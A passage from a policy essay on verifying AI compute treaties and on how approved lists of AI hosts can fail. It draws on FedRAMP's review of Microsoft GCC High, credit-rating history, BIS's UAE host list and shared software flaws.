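The objection is weaker against proposals with higher limits. The same 5,000 chips would need more than six years to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> calculations that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about six years a developer could do with 10<sup>24</sup> calculations what now takes 10<sup>27</sup>, so the limit would have to keep falling. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training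 methods, though that restriction is probably even harder to verify than the location of chips.

### Commercial secrets

Companies would object to what inspectors could learn. Before a training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, an American developer would have to show its training code and data to the treaty body's staff, and Chinese inspectors would be at the site. Scher and colleagues propose logging all access and forbidding inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas.

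International nuclear inspectors already work under confidentiality rules, with criminal penalties for leaks. But in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The operators of a Chinese data centre would have reason to fear the same, as would the operators of an American one visited by Chinese inspectors.

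Inspectors might be able to check for secret work without reading all of a site's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspector's equipment records a timestamped hash (a short fingerprint) of all data entering and leaving a site. The inspector can't read the data from the hashes, but can later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches them. Traffic that no declared job explains would be evidence of secret work. The method tests only whether the declaration is complete, so someone would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed, which could mean looking at the code.

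Sites that only serve finished models could reveal even less. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than serving does, so Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the cables. An inspector could check the cables without seeing the model. This wouldn't work at sites used to train new models, where developers have the most to hide from competitors.

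## How approved lists fail

A list can do harm even when officials follow its procedures and sellers check every name. For example, approval costs money, which burdens the smallest hosts most.

### The price of getting in

Any approval cost that doesn't grow with the host takes a larger share of a small host's revenue. As an invented example, if assessors, paperwork and extra staff cost every approved host $2 million a year, a firm that rents out 200 chips at $2 an hour would spend more than half of its revenue on approval, because it earns at most $3.5 million a year. The small cloud firm in Madrid, with 4,000 chips, would spend 3 percent, and a company with 100,000 chips about 0.1 percent.

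The Madrid firm would lose more from leaving its chips idle while it waited for approval than from paying the fee. A large company can bear the wait because it still has revenue from its other halls.

Customers would pay more because of the lost competition. In June 2025 Amazon cut its standard price for an H100 by 44 percent, to about $6.90 an hour, while specialist cloud firms advertised the same chip for $2 to $3. (In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving H200s, a later chip, by about 15 percent.) The comparison is rough, because big customers negotiate discounts and Amazon's service includes more. But a customer who had to move from a host charging $2.50 an hour to one charging $6.90 would pay about $39 million more a year for 1,000 chips.

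The market is already concentrated. Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending, estimated that Amazon had 28 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure at the end of 2025, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent. Those shares include ordinary computing as well as AI, but exclude chips that developers such as Meta run for themselves. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist in renting out AI chips, had about $5 billion in revenue in 2025, compared with about $129 billion for Amazon's cloud business.

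Credit ratings are the best-documented case of an approved list that stayed nearly closed. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and published no criteria for anyone else. It added four more agencies over the next 17 years, but by 2000 mergers had reduced the list to the original three. In 2006 Congress replaced the informal procedure with registration and gave the SEC 90 days to act on each application. More agencies then registered, but more than a decade later the original three still accounted for about 95 percent of outstanding ratings. They already led the market before 1975, so the list probably explains only part of their dominance.

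FedRAMP's redesign is meant to make entry cheaper. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full version of the faster process at the level closest to the old Moderate. That is encouraging for small software companies but weaker evidence about hosts, because Perplexity runs largely on other companies' clouds and didn't have to prove much about any data center of its own.

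A listing body can reduce the burden on small hosts by making it cheaper to prove compliance. Inspectors could examine the design and the empty hall before the chips arrive, and the listing body could charge by the number of chips and accept an audit shared by several customers. The security standard itself has to stay the same for small hosts, because weights stolen from them are just as useful to the thief.

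### Names without reasons

BIS put ten companies on its UAE list on the day it opened the application procedure. The eight American ones include Apple, which doesn't rent AI chips to other companies, but not Anthropic, one of the leading developers, or CoreWeave. Lambda and Crusoe, two smaller American companies that rent out AI chips, are also missing.

BIS gave no reason for any of these choices in its Federal Register rule. The absent companies may not have asked to be listed, or may have no plans in the UAE. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". No published evidence connects that dispute to the list. But a listing body that publishes no reasons can't easily answer people who suspect a connection, even if it acted fairly.

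Companies that want to join have little guidance on how to apply. Lawyers writing in National Law Review describe the procedure as "newly-established, but undefined". BIS refers applicants to its general regulation on advisory opinions, which doesn't cover these requests, and hadn't explained what they should submit. None of the eight American entries has an expiry date, so those companies may never face the test that later applicants do.

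Officials have a fair argument for discretion. Some of what they know about a company comes from intelligence they can't publish, and a smuggler could design a front company to meet a precise checklist. Exclusion is also fairly mild in the UAE, where an unlisted company can apply for licences that BIS will usually presume it should approve, though the delay still helps competitors that don't have to wait.

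BIS could keep its discretion and still publish a list of required documents, the number of applications and how long each took. It could give refused companies written reasons, and let a reviewer with security clearance check any secret reasons. The original ten would then have to pass the same review within, say, two years.

### Licensing in practice

A larger dispute about unpublished criteria concerns the models themselves. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI calling for a voluntary framework for testing models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners". It also told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on July 8 that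 the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because officials decide which models may be released, when and to whom. Critics of regulation have also made this complaint. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

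The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. The June order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". That is accurate, but it applies only to that section. Commerce's power over exports comes from elsewhere, so the government can keep a model off the market even without a licensing scheme under the order.

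The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, since Commerce used a legal power against it. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, though this was evidently not its first choice, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The Center's claim that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat is an inference. The Center also accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

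Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. Officials finished the framework in August and told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish it, according to Semafor, whose questions about the reason went unanswered. Some companies outside the meeting may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be joining. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the document was still private. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two aren't independent.)

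OpenAI's group of partners was in effect an approved list of users, with no public way to apply. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. An equivalent law for a list of hosts would set out who can approve or remove a host and let a court examine the reasons.

### Too important to remove

Microsoft sells a version of its office software called Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) to agencies and contractors that hold sensitive data. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal records and interviews. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product reached FedRAMP's office that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, and agreed to start with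 the email service. Microsoft took months to send a paper on its encryption strategy, and the paper left out where encryption began and ended.

After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers had not moved beyond the email service. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start again. A new director reopened the case in 2024. His team reviewed only two of the many services, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

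FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The reviewers wrote that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Agencies had been free to use the product during the review, and defence contractors such as Boeing had bought it too, so each year of delay made refusal harder. A rule that allows use during review benefits slow applicants, whatever the reason for the delay.

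Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems "where possible". Its negotiator blamed FedRAMP for demanding diagrams without a standard for drawing them. The GSA, which oversees FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The Justice Department declined to comment.

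FedRAMP's decision wasn't plainly wrong. It attached conditions to its approval and warned agencies, and Microsoft says it has met the conditions. Justice officials regarded the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centres, and moving several agencies off it quickly could have exposed more data than it protected. ProPublica's account doesn't identify any theft resulting from the gaps. But agencies that check only whether a service is approved would miss the warning.

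In a second case, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025) revealed in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, enter the engineers' instructions. Many escorts lacked the skill to recognise malicious instructions. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said.

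The department's reviewers had accepted a security plan that described the escorts. ProPublica found that the 125-page plan Microsoft submitted in February 2025 referred only to "non-screened personnel" and did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and called the sessions "tightly monitored". It had demonstrated the process to its assessor, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its cheaper cloud for other agencies.

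Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon work days after the first report. The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation, and then tightened its rules for cloud providers. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that a law signed that December bars anyone in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft remained a supplier throughout. Pressure short of removal changed its conduct quickly once reporters exposed the arrangement, but by then it had lasted nearly a decade.

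The body running an AI list would also lose the ability to refuse a host if agencies and developers could use that host while its application was pending. Limiting how many customers or chips the host could have during the review would keep refusal possible. To remove a host after approval, the body needs the other hosts to have enough spare capacity to take over its work. For *n* equal hosts, this means none can normally run at more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. With three hosts, a third of the chips must sit idle, which nobody will pay for, and with ten hosts, a tenth. The cost of entry keeps the list short, so it also makes listed hosts harder to remove.

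With a short list, officials could decide beforehand which services would stop if they had to remove a host, or they could remove one data hall or service at a time.

### Who pays the certifier

Microsoft hired the assessors who examined GCC High. Two of the firms, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed, according to a former reviewer who spoke to ProPublica. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in official reports. These conversations alerted reviewers to problems that an agency reading only the reports would have missed.

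Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP still put Kratos on a corrective plan, which Kratos disagreed with. The GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record problems formally.

Credit ratings show what can happen when certifiers compete for such clients on a large scale. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's, and the accounting researchers Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, because its ratings rose.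 Since the bonds were the same, this is fairly good evidence that who pays affects the rating.

By the 2000s, a bank that bundled mortgages into securities could go to another rating agency if it disliked a proposed rating, and a few such banks supplied much of the agencies' work. Congress's commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Besides the pressure to keep the banks' business, the agencies' models contributed to the failure by assuming that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that honest analysts could make.

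The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules and to write their own standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas and banks' own analysis, and the SEC was still deleting references to ratings in 2023. Regulators stopped requiring ratings, but investors kept using them and the largest rating agencies kept their market. Likewise, if a government stopped recognizing a certificate for AI hosts, lenders and customers might still demand it.

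Changing who chooses and pays the certifier is a more direct remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, remeasured some of the factories and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

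A listing body could copy most of this by charging hosts a fixed fee and choosing the assessor itself. Second visits would work well for checking the speed of a hall's internet connection, which anyone can remeasure, but less well for checking whether a technician has taken a bribe. The listing body would also need people to read the reports. In 2026, FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget while it approved services at a record pace. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp, but the GSA says the programme's oversight is stronger than before.

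Penalties for lying help too. In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against a former Accenture employee, whom they accuse of hiding a cloud platform's defects from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which doesn't face charges, says it reported the matter itself.

### Moving off the list

Customers who dislike a list's conditions can look for hosts outside it. Suppose that, before a list exists, 2 in every 1,000 customers misuse their computing power each year. Listed hosts cut that to 1 in 1,000, but customers who leave for unlisted hosts face no checks, and 10 in 1,000 of them misuse theirs. The list reduces misuse only if fewer than about 11 percent of customers leave. Dishonest customers have the most reason to leave, so the misuse rate among those who leave is probably higher, which would lower that limit further.

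Chip diversion is the closest evidence. The surge in Southeast Asia's chip imports and the Megaspeed affair both followed tighter American controls on China. Some of the surge came from American cloud companies building large data centres in Malaysia, and some came from smuggling. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

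Displacement is rarely complete, though. The criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting, and found that crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations. Nearby places became safer about as often. Much of that crime was opportunistic, so the result probably understates how often a well-funded buyer of AI chips would go elsewhere. For such a buyer, the main effect of a list may be higher prices and longer delays.

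Officials lose less oversight if they can still track hosts that leave the list. A second tier could require unlisted hosts only to register their chips and owners, at little cost, and let them serve ordinary customers. Anyone avoiding registered hosts would then have to use one that was operating illegally, which would give investigators something to look for.

### Failing together

Hosts that stay on the list may share a weakness, especially if the same criteria steer them to the same products. If each of five hosts has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all five are breached that year is about 3 in a billion. If all five run the same program, and it has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that leads to a serious breach of every host that year, the chance is at least 1 in 100.

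Cloud outages show how one fault can spread. In June 2025 Google changed a policy setting and left some fields blank. The change reached its data centres worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Every region ran the same faulty code, so customers who had spread their work over several of Google's regions were still exposed. Some customers had trouble for more than seven hours. That October, two copies of an automated program at Amazon interfered with each other and erased the address record of a central database in Virginia. Perplexity was among the many services that went down.

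Neither outage involved theft, but a shared flaw can expose data in the same way. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many hosts use to run customers' programs on AI chips. With a three-line file, a customer could break out of their own program and take control of the server, including any other customer's model on it. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments had vulnerable versions. A host with guards, vetted staff and a valid certificate could still be running a vulnerable version.

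Widely used products have advantages. More researchers look for flaws in Nvidia's software than in one small host's own program, and one patch fixes every copy. Listing bodies can keep much of that benefit by requiring results, such as keeping each customer's data separate, rather than particular products. They can also require every host to install urgent patches within a day or two, and record which versions each host runs so that they know whom to contact.

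A second host that uses different chips and software can protect a developer well against outages, but it also holds another copy of the weights that thieves could steal. A developer that fears theft more than outages might reasonably keep only one host.
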